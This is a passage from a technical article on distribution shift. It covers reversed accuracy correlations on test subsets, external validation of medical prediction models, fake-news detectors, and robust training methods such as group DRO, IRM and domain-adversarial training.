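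The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The chest X-ray models learned to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, using four collections for training. The shifted test set was a fifth collection from a single institution. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test X-rays and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For the camera traps, it was 0.89 over all 6,122 photographs from the new site and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

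For each test set, the next table shows the largest subset they tried that still had a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Its figures come from the paper's appendix, which gives −0.46 instead of −0.60 for the 55,000 X-rays. The last column is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme scores affect it less.

| Test set | Full size | Correlation, all | Subset size | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
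|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments (text) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
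| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The evidence is strongest for the X-rays and the comments. On 50,000 X-rays, 70% of the test set, both kinds of correlation were below −0.8, so the rising trend over the whole test set must come mainly from the other 30%. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation was positive, so the reversal depends on a few models with unusual scores. The same may apply to the 1,000 camera-trap photographs, where the rank correlation was only −0.22.

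### Could the search itself produce the reversal?

A test set of thousands of images has so many subsets that a search through them might find one where the better models do worse by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several checks relevant to this possibility.

The correlation stayed positive in random subsets, at 0.84 on 55,000 X-rays and 0.89 on 1,000 camera-trap photographs. Taking a smaller sample therefore doesn't reverse the correlation, but this result doesn't test the search, because the random subsets weren't optimised.

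The best protection against a chance result is to test on a separate group of models. The search used 60% of the models, tuning used another 20%, and the reported correlations come from the last 20%. If the search had only exploited lucky answers by particular models, the reversal should have disappeared in the new ones. Because models with similar designs may make the same mistakes, the researchers also tried keeping each family of networks entirely on one side of the split. The correlation on the X-rays changed in strength but remained negative, so chance is a poor explanation for that result.

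They also compared their subsets with the images that the models misclassified most often, to see whether the search had simply found hard or mislabelled images. On the 1,000 hardest X-rays the correlation was 0.00, against −0.93 for the searched subset of that size. This is weak evidence, because if nearly every model gets every image wrong, their accuracies differ too little to correlate. The larger subsets are more informative. On the 55,000 most misclassified X-rays the correlation was 0.84, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal at that size.

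Mislabelled images could still contribute. A better classifier would more often give the true answer for such an image, and the test would count that answer as wrong. This would also happen with new models, so holding out some models does not rule out the effect.

Some findings suggest that spurious features cause the reversal. A subset of 5,000 X-rays differed from the full collection in patients' sex and race and in how often support devices appeared in the image, all of which models could use as cues. When images were instead chosen for being least like the training data, as measured by CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the correlations were often positive, so unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the reversal. Vision-language models used without training on these datasets also showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang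 and colleagues do not take this as proof of robustness, because both test sets may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar.

These correlations don't measure how much accuracy is lost. If accuracy on a subset fell steadily from 80.0% to 79.5% as ID accuracy rose, the correlation could be close to −1 even though the drop would matter little in practice. In one version of the paper's abstract, the positive trend is "often" an artefact of aggregation. The NeurIPS version has the more cautious "can be", which fits the evidence better.

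### Tests that cannot expose a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular test sets are unsuitable for detecting spurious features. To see why, suppose that in the Gaussian model the background matches the bird in 95% of training images and 90% of test images. The rule that uses both features drops from 94.2% to 89.7% accuracy, but still beats the rule based on the bird alone, which scores 84.1%. A researcher would see the shift and the loss of accuracy but still rank the rule that depends on the background first. The rule based on the bird alone ranks first only if the background matches in fewer than about 84% of test images.

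*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by three of the same researchers, states the general condition that the non-causal correlation must reverse or become much weaker in the test data. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. It shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold, so a rising line is a sign that the test set does not meet them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found such a line in most of the leading datasets they examined.

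*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the classifier learned to look for the tube. If it is tested on X-rays from another hospital where most patients with the condition also have tubes, it may do well but still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

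A test set without a line is not necessarily a good test for spurious features, as the result with Gaussian noise shows. A test set with a line can still be useful. For example, an ecologist who wants to know how accurate a classifier will be at new cameras needs test sites that resemble the likely ones, whether or not the backgrounds there are misleading. Some researchers go further and argue that a correlation that holds across domains in aggregate is not spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that it can still harm the people or cases for which it fails. They recommend searching every new test set for subsets where the correlation fails and reporting accuracy on the large ones separately.

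Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building better tests by looking for natural interventions. These are events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without a researcher arranging the change.

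## Classifiers moved to new hospitals and new kinds of text

Hospitals often use classifiers developed elsewhere, so they have a practical reason to test them on their own patients. Medical researchers call this external validation, which means scoring a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. An external validation uses whatever patients the new hospital has, whereas Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues had to search a collection of chest X-rays for images on which better models did worse. The results of external validation vary a great deal, partly because a model can fail at a new hospital in two separate ways.

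### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Most medical classifiers give each patient a score, and doctors act on scores above some threshold. The usual measure of how well the scores rank patients is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half.

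Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The ill patient scores higher in five of the six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Calibration depends on the scores themselves. One common check fits the line

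log-odds of the outcome = a + b · (log-odds of the predicted risk).

A well-calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. For example, if the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) have an actual risk of 75% (odds of 3 to 1), and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%.

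A model can lose calibration and still rank patients equally well. The hypothetical test has an AUROC of 0.90 in both the developers' population and the screening clinic, but a positive result means a 90% chance of illness in the developers' population and 32% at the clinic. Under covariate shift, a model can also stay calibrated while its AUROC falls. Suppose a model gives every patient exactly the right risk. If half the patients at one hospital have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, its AUROC is 0.90. At a second hospital, where half have a 30% risk and half have a 70% risk, its AUROC is 0.70, although every predicted risk is still right. The patients at the second hospital are harder to rank because their risks are more alike.

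A hospital with some labelled patients of its own can estimate a and b and correct the predictions. As long as b is positive, the correction does not change how the model ranks patients. For example, *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* describes a model that predicts death within a year for people with gastrointestinal cancer. In 8,456 admissions from an outside database, deaths were 1.8 times as common as the model predicted. Recalibration reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), from 0.277 to 0.227. Deaths followed about 45% of these admissions, so predicting 45% for everyone would score about 0.247, which is better than the original model but worse than the recalibrated one. The model's AUROC, 0.676 before recalibration, barely changed.

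### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first external validations of neural networks for X-rays. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives the networks' AUROC on new patients.

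| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The most striking drop is from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 in Indiana, but the first figure was inflated by the difference in pneumonia rates between the two pooled hospitals. Doctors had found signs of pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. As a result, in roughly 73% of the pairs of ill and healthy patients used to calculate the pooled AUROC, the ill patient was from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. When the two hospitals were tested separately, the network trained on both scored 0.733 at one and 0.805 at the other, so it ranked the Indiana patients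 about as well as those at the hospitals it was trained on.

The columns for single hospitals give a fairer comparison, because the test patients stay the same. At Mount Sinai, training on local X-rays instead of NIH ones raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.802. At NIH, local training raised it from 0.717 to 0.750. Some of this advantage may come from learning local labelling habits. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labelled positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites.

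Differences between hospitals can also act as spurious features. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. A metal marker that technicians place beside the patient helped identify the hospital, but most parts of the image were sufficient by themselves. Even within Mount Sinai, a network always distinguished the emergency department's portable X-rays from those taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common. The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers.

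To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with equal numbers of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. This second gap is far too large to be due to chance. The drop in Indiana from 0.732 to 0.641 is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

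Calibration transferred very poorly. Calibration slopes ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH to 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. Large errors are unsurprising, because pneumonia was about 28 times as common at one hospital as at the other.

### Validations since 2025

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a journal paper about a model that flags high-risk pregnancies from measurements such as blood pressure and blood glucose. Its developers trained it on Asian datasets, after removing 1,987 duplicate records that could have inflated its test score. Its AUROC fell from 0.964 in internal testing to 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. With the threshold set so that 80% of low-risk women were correctly classified, the model identified 95.7% of high-risk women in the internal test and 74.5% in Nigeria. Calibration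 also worsened, with the expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies) rising from 0.045 to 0.234.

The choice of training data made about as much difference as the move to Nigeria. In Nigeria, models trained on one of the source datasets had an AUROC of 0.920, and models trained on another had 0.816. The worst result was an AUROC of 0.581, for the third of women with the highest blood glucose. But this group has only about 127 records, and the 95% interval runs from 0.430 to 0.732. Women with similar glucose levels are also harder to rank when glucose is one of the main predictors, so an AUROC below the overall figure would be normal even without a shift.

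A model that predicts long intensive-care stays for heart-bypass patients also became worse at ranking patients by risk and less well calibrated on new data. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tested it on 5,972 patients from a second US database. The AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.645 and the calibration slope from 0.973 to 0.634. The predicted number of long stays was within 5% of the actual number, so comparing these totals alone would not have revealed that the individual predictions were too extreme.

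The largest of these recent tests concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined later external tests, with a total cohort of 922,754, and obtained 0.65. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. The company's definition of a sepsis case also differed from the clinical one.

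Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits, so the second version's higher scores cannot be due to easier patients.

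Each health system had first tuned the new model on its own past patients, so this was not a test on entirely new hospitals. The results also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The model ranked patients well, but the hospitals needed different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Each hospital therefore needs labelled data from its own patients to choose a threshold and, as part of monitoring after release, to check that it still works.

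### Models that transferred well

Some models keep their accuracy without local tuning. *Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation* describes networks trained to detect signs of an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder in recordings made while the rhythm is normal. The training data came from an urban academic hospital. The networks performed comparably in suburban practices and in public and private hospitals in a European country, although every institution used different recording machines and the European patients were younger and more of them smoked.

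*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, found three that had been externally validated. On new patients, one model's AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931, another's fell from 0.885 to 0.880, and the third's rose from 0.849 to 0.861, but the third model was poorly calibrated. *Clinical, endoscopic, and pathological features of synchronous multiple early-stage colorectal cancer* reports a similar result for a model for patients with several early bowel cancers at once. At a second centre, the model's AUROC was 0.864, higher than in development, but its calibration slope was 1.61 and its predicted risks were much too low. That test had only 161 patients, of whom 16 had multiple cancers.

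The kind of input may affect how well a model transfers. The review *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* describes a brain-scan model that was 96.4% accurate on its original data and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in India. A voice model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on groups of speakers left out of training. For a model in the review's motor and handwriting category, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of training, where guessing would give 50%. A plausible explanation is that voices and handwriting vary with language in a way that brain scans do not, but the models also differ in their patients and design.

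### How much of a drop is the model's fault

Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies, published up to December 2023, of models that predict when intensive-care patients will deteriorate. Only 84 included an external validation. AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140.

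The average drop probably overstates the effect of the move. When a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues used the one with the best internal result, and the highest of several scores is partly luck. The sample is also narrow, because 83% of the validated studies used one or both of the same two US databases.

Publication could bias such figures in either direction. Teams may leave out results that show their own model failing elsewhere, and independent teams may find failures easier to publish than successes. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of publication bias. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy*, which combined studies of stomach-cancer detection, reported an AUROC of 0.97 in internal tests and 0.89 in external ones. A test for publication bias was significant for the external results, but these came from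 only four studies, too few to say much about the size of the bias.

Differences in case mix, the kinds of patients a hospital treats, are easier to check. Researchers train a second model to predict which dataset a patient came from, much as Cai and colleagues did with employment records. If its AUROC is near 0.5, the two groups are alike in the variables it uses. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* trained models on children with dengue in Vietnam and tested them on others in Thailand. The AUROC for distinguishing the two groups was 0.84, and the AUROC of the dengue models was 11% lower in Thailand for one outcome and 17% lower for another. *The MAGENTA Model for Individual Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality* found a smaller difference between two groups of patients with a chronic lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC of its mortality model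 fell from 0.82 to 0.75, about 9%.

Case mix may therefore account for part of both drops. The drops still matter, because the Thai doctors would have to treat the patients they have. In Thailand, one of the dengue models raised false alarms for 13% of the children who did not go into shock, compared with 47% for the World Health Organization's warning signs. But it missed 26% of those who did, while the warning signs missed 6%.

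### Fake news by subject and by dataset

Text classifiers have similar problems. *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that judge from a post's text and image whether it is fake news. One dataset, Weibo21, has 9,074 posts on nine subjects from the Chinese social network Sina Weibo. A detector called MMDFND was right on 88.65% of posts overall, but its accuracy ranged from 75.00% on science posts to 97.37% on military ones. All nine subjects were in the training data, so these figures show uneven accuracy across familiar subjects and do not measure transfer to a new one.

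A lack of data may not fully explain the detector's lower score on science posts. The dataset has 236 science posts and 2,615 about society, but the detector did best on military posts, and there are only 339 of those. Chance may also have played a part. The science and military percentages match 21 correct out of 28 and 37 correct out of 38, and if the test sets were that small, the margin of error for science would be about 16 points.

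Feng and colleagues then built a more even dataset, with between 1,282 and 1,627 posts per subject. MMDFND's accuracy on science was 91.10%, and the gap between its best and worst subjects shrank from 22.4 points to 3.7. But the new posts made the science task easier. The share of fakes among science posts fell from 39% to 20%, so labelling every one real would have been 80% accurate, up from 61%. False-positive and false-negative rates also still varied more between subjects than accuracy did. Each subject's differences from the two overall rates added up to about 13 points on average, down from 18.

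Feng and colleagues trained four detectors on an older dataset, Weibo, and tested them on Weibo21. The detectors' accuracy was between 14 and 28 points lower on Weibo21 than on Weibo. MMDFND fell from 91.47% to 75.28%, and it was below 80% on every subject. Harder posts cannot explain most of its drop, because it reached 88.65% on Weibo21 when it was trained on that dataset.

Both collections come from the same social network and cover mostly the same subjects, but the share of fakes within a subject differs. In the older collection, 74% of health posts and 43% of military posts are fake, compared with 52% and 65% in Weibo21. A detector that had learned these rates from one collection would apply the wrong ones to the other, like a pneumonia network that relies on the hospital. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because health was MMDFND's second-best subject after the move.

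## Training methods meant to withstand shift

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss, even when this means doing badly in some domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two candidate rules. One has an error of 30% in every domain, while the other makes no errors in half of the domains and has an error of 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%.

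Researchers have proposed many alternatives to empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Each assumes something about how the training domains relate to the domains where the classifier is used, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group has the highest:

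minimise over f: the maximum over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g].

Group DRO assumes that the distribution in use is a mixture of the training groups in unknown proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest group loss. In the Gaussian model of the bird and its background, putting any weight on the background, positive or negative, lowers accuracy in one of the two groups. Group DRO therefore selects the rule that uses only the bird, which has 84.1% accuracy in both groups.

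Sagawa and colleagues train the network while keeping a weight q for each group, and repeat three steps:

1. Draw a group, then an example from it, and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Adjust the network to lower the loss on this example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

The method increases the weight of groups with high losses, so they influence the network more. It needs a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training example, but it does not need group labels when the classifier is in use.

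Group DRO can fail when a large network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and the largest group loss provides almost no training signal. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. A strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every example, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%.

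Small groups are still the easiest to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, the added term is about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

They also compared group DRO with the simpler remedy of drawing training examples from each group equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy after a wider search over settings. The task in the third dataset is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is a spurious sign of contradiction in that dataset.

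| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity photographs | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling brings most of the benefit on the two image datasets but fails on the sentence pairs, apparently because it gives too much weight to the rare group and too little to the others. Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%.

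The assumption about mixtures also means that group DRO offers no protection for a group missing from the training data. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, used it to train a classifier on Waterbirds without any waterbirds on land. The classifier's accuracy on that group was 61.4%, compared with 90.6% when the training data included labelled images from the group.

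### Retraining only the last layer

Most image classifiers use a large network to turn a photograph into a list of features, then a last layer to score each class by a weighted sum of those features. In last-layer retraining, developers train the whole network in the ordinary way, freeze the earlier layers, and fit a new last layer to a small dataset in which every group is equally common. This second step still minimises an average loss, but it uses balanced data and adjusts far fewer weights. Developers need group labels only for the small dataset.

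This can be enough if the frozen features are like those in the Gaussian model, where balancing the data makes the best weight on the background zero. But a balanced set built from the Waterbirds training data can have at most 4 × 56 = 224 images without repeats. A standard network produces about 2,000 features per image, so without a penalty, even the last layer could overfit.

The method assumes that the frozen features carry the information needed to recognise the object in every group, because no choice of last layer can recover information that the features have lost. This assumption can fail when the new images look very different from those used to train the features. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives results for the four image styles of PACS, with the pretrained part of the network frozen. ERM scored 93.2% when photographs were the held-out style, but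 only 37.6% when sketches were. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained 79.1% on sketches by training all the layers, though with a larger network.

### One classifier that is best in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, aims to work in new domains as well as in mixtures of the old ones. Suppose the background matches the bird in 90% of the photographs from one domain and 80% of those from another. A classifier that sees only the background should be 90% confident in the first domain and 80% confident in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. If the shape of the bird has the same relation to the label everywhere, one classifier based on shape can be best in both. IRM looks for features Φ with this property:

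minimise the average loss over domains, such that the last layer β is the best possible one for Φ in every domain.

This is hard to solve exactly. In practice, the training algorithm minimises the average over domains of

R_e(Φ, β) + λ · ‖∇_β R_e(Φ, β)‖²,

where R_e is the loss in domain e and ∇_β is its gradient with respect to the last layer. When β is the best last layer for a domain, that gradient is zero. The second term therefore penalises features for which the shared layer could be improved in some domain, and λ sets how heavily.

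In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed this objective assuming unlimited data from each domain. In their model, core features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while the centres of the spurious features vary. If the inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM is guaranteed to find the right classifier only when there are more training domains than spurious features.

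An example with two domains and two spurious cues shows how IRM can fail. The background cue is centred on ±2 in domain A and ±1 in domain B, with the sign set by the label, and a lighting cue is centred on ±1 in A and ±2 in B. All features vary independently around their centres with a standard deviation of 1. Each cue's relation to the label changes between the domains, but their sum is centred on ±3 in both, so IRM's condition allows a classifier to use it. Combining the sum with a core feature that gives 84.1% accuracy by itself raises accuracy to 99% in both domains, so minimising the loss favours using the sum. In a new domain where both cues are reversed, with centres of ∓1, the same classifier is right only 20% of the time.

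A third training domain with centres of ±1 for both cues would rule out the sum, and no other combination of the two cues would satisfy the condition. But photographs may have thousands of spurious properties, and the DomainBed datasets have only three to six domains.

For non-linear features, even many domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that ignores the spurious features near the training domains and behaves like ERM elsewhere. With many spurious features, its penalty is tiny, because very few training examples lie in the region where it behaves like ERM. Its accuracy can be close to zero in a sufficiently different domain where the spurious correlations are reversed. They derived similar results for several later variants, including one that penalises differences in loss between domains. They proved that the objective permits such a classifier,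 but did not establish whether training would find it.

### Making domains indistinguishable

Other methods try to remove every sign of an input's domain from its features. They are based on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which includes a divergence term that is small if the features look the same in both domains.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a way to learn such features, which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) also uses. The network's features feed into two classifiers, one predicting the label and the other the domain. Each classifier learns to do its own task well, while the feature extractor is adjusted to minimise

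label loss − α · domain loss,

so that the features help with the label and hinder the prediction of the domain. A "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the domain classifier makes this possible in ordinary training. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −α on the way back. The domain classifier needs no class labels, so developers can use unlabelled inputs from the place where they intend to deploy the classifier. A simpler method, CORAL, matches the means and covariances of the features across domains.

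Alignment fails when the label proportions differ. In the hypothetical medical test, half of the developers' patients were ill, but only 5% of those at the screening clinic are. If the features have the same distribution in both places, any classifier that uses them will label the same share of patients as ill in both. A classifier that is perfect on the developers' patients will therefore label half of the clinic's patients as ill, and be wrong about at least 45% of all patients there. Even for an imperfect classifier, the error rates in the two places add up to at least 45%. Aligning the features separately within each class avoids this, but requires labels, or guesses at them, in every domain.

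Spurious features can also make matching the overall distributions counterproductive. In bird photographs, for example, it may align the backgrounds instead of the birds. Kim and colleagues found that domain-adversarial training with 100 unlabelled images per digit from the new domain raised accuracy from 63.4% to 82.0% when moving from one collection of handwritten digits to another. On images of waterbirds on land, however, it lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 35.8%. They attribute this sort of failure to spurious cues. But all the images from the new domain showed waterbirds, compared with less than a quarter of the training images, so the difference in label proportions may be an equally important cause.

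### Adapting with 56 unlabelled images

Kim and colleagues designed their own method for such cases. They first train an ordinary network and freeze its features. They then draw ten random subsamples of the training data, each a fifth of its size, and fit a separate last layer to each. For a photograph x from the new domain, a weighted mixture of the ten layers' predictions serves as a provisional label. A final classifier f is trained to minimise

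the maximum over mixture weights of the average over x of [the maximum of ℓ(f(z′), provisional label of x) over z′ within ε of x's features].

The outer maximum protects against relying on the wrong layers, and limits how far the weights may move from equal values. The inner maximum accounts for the small number of new images by letting each image's features shift by up to ε.

Accuracy rose from 48.4% with ERM to 87.3% on Waterbirds, where the 56 waterbirds on land were the unlabelled new domain. It rose from 35.5% to 85.0% on the celebrity photographs, but only from 0.9% to 7.5% on coloured digits.

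Kim and colleagues chose the settings for all the methods using a few labelled examples from the new domain, though their own method still reached 83.3% on Waterbirds when they chose its settings without such labels. A more serious problem is that every test image is a waterbird, so a program that always answered "waterbird" would score 100%. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero, because it would misclassify every landbird. The 87.3% therefore cannot be compared with group DRO's 91.4%, and it doesn't show how many landbirds the adapted classifier would get wrong.

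It is also unclear why random subsamples should help so much. Each would contain roughly 950 images with nearly the same mix of birds and backgrounds, and none would contain a waterbird on land.

### Altered copies and the directions they cover

Data augmentation still minimises the average loss, but on randomly altered copies of each input that keep the original label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of it as removing features, because colour is of little use to a classifier trained on randomly recoloured photographs. Augmentation assumes that the alterations leave the correct label unchanged and resemble the shift that will occur. Recolouring would be a mistake when classifying birds that differ mainly in plumage colour.

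Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested both a shift that augmentation could imitate and one that it could not. For the first, they collected 30,000 images of paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A standard network misclassified 63.9% of them. Training it with two kinds of augmentation, AugMix and DeepAugment, lowered this to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. AugMix chains simple image operations at random. DeepAugment passes each image through a second network after randomly distorting that network's weights.

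To test the effect of a geographic shift, researchers trained classifiers to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then tested them on photographs from France. Error rates roughly doubled, and no augmentation helped much, since altering a photograph's texture does not reproduce the differences between North American and French shopfronts.

*The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) gives a condition for a training penalty to protect a model against a shift. The shift changes the input by Δ but leaves the label the same, and the matrix Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ] summarises these changes. A second matrix, Σ′, describes the directions in which training penalises sensitivity. In a linear model, if Σ′ covers every direction in which Σ is non-zero, a strong enough penalty makes the output's response to the shift arbitrarily small. If Σ′ misses a direction,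 part of the response can remain however strong the penalty is.

Suppose a linear rule gives weight 0.6 to a horizontal coordinate and 0.8 to a vertical one, and the horizontal coordinate picks up noise with variance 1 when the rule is used. The average squared change in the output is 0.6² = 0.36. A penalty of strength λ divides the weight in each direction it covers by 1 + 2λ. With λ = 2, penalising the horizontal direction reduces its weight to 0.12 and the average squared change to 0.014. Penalising only the vertical direction leaves the average squared change at 0.36 for every λ.

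When the directions are unknown, Rajput recommends penalising all of them equally. In the example, this also reduces the squared change to 0.014. But it divides both weights by 5, so the sign of the output, and therefore the predicted label, stays the same for every input. A smaller change in the output does not by itself make a linear classifier more accurate.

Rajput proves the condition only for linear models. For neural networks, he added noise to small pictures of clothing in 16 directions that he knew in advance. Accuracy was 39.9% with no correction, 44.1% after removing sensitivity to the wrong directions, 65.5% after spreading the correction evenly and 75.8% after removing sensitivity to the 16 noisy directions. Developers seldom know these directions, and estimating them remains an open problem. The theory also excludes the shifts that group DRO and IRM address, which change the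 label or the strength of a spurious cue.

### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, many papers had reported improvements over ERM, but they used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods, including ERM, under the same conditions on the seven DomainBed datasets. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

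They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways. The first uses validation images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the one left out. The third uses labelled images from the test domain, which would not be available in practice. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for five of the methods. Group DRO treats each training domain as a group.

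| Method | Training domains | Left-out training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list earlier published results for four datasets, and ERM beat the best of them on all four, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that the larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this, but they do not rule out that other methods could gain as much from the same changes.

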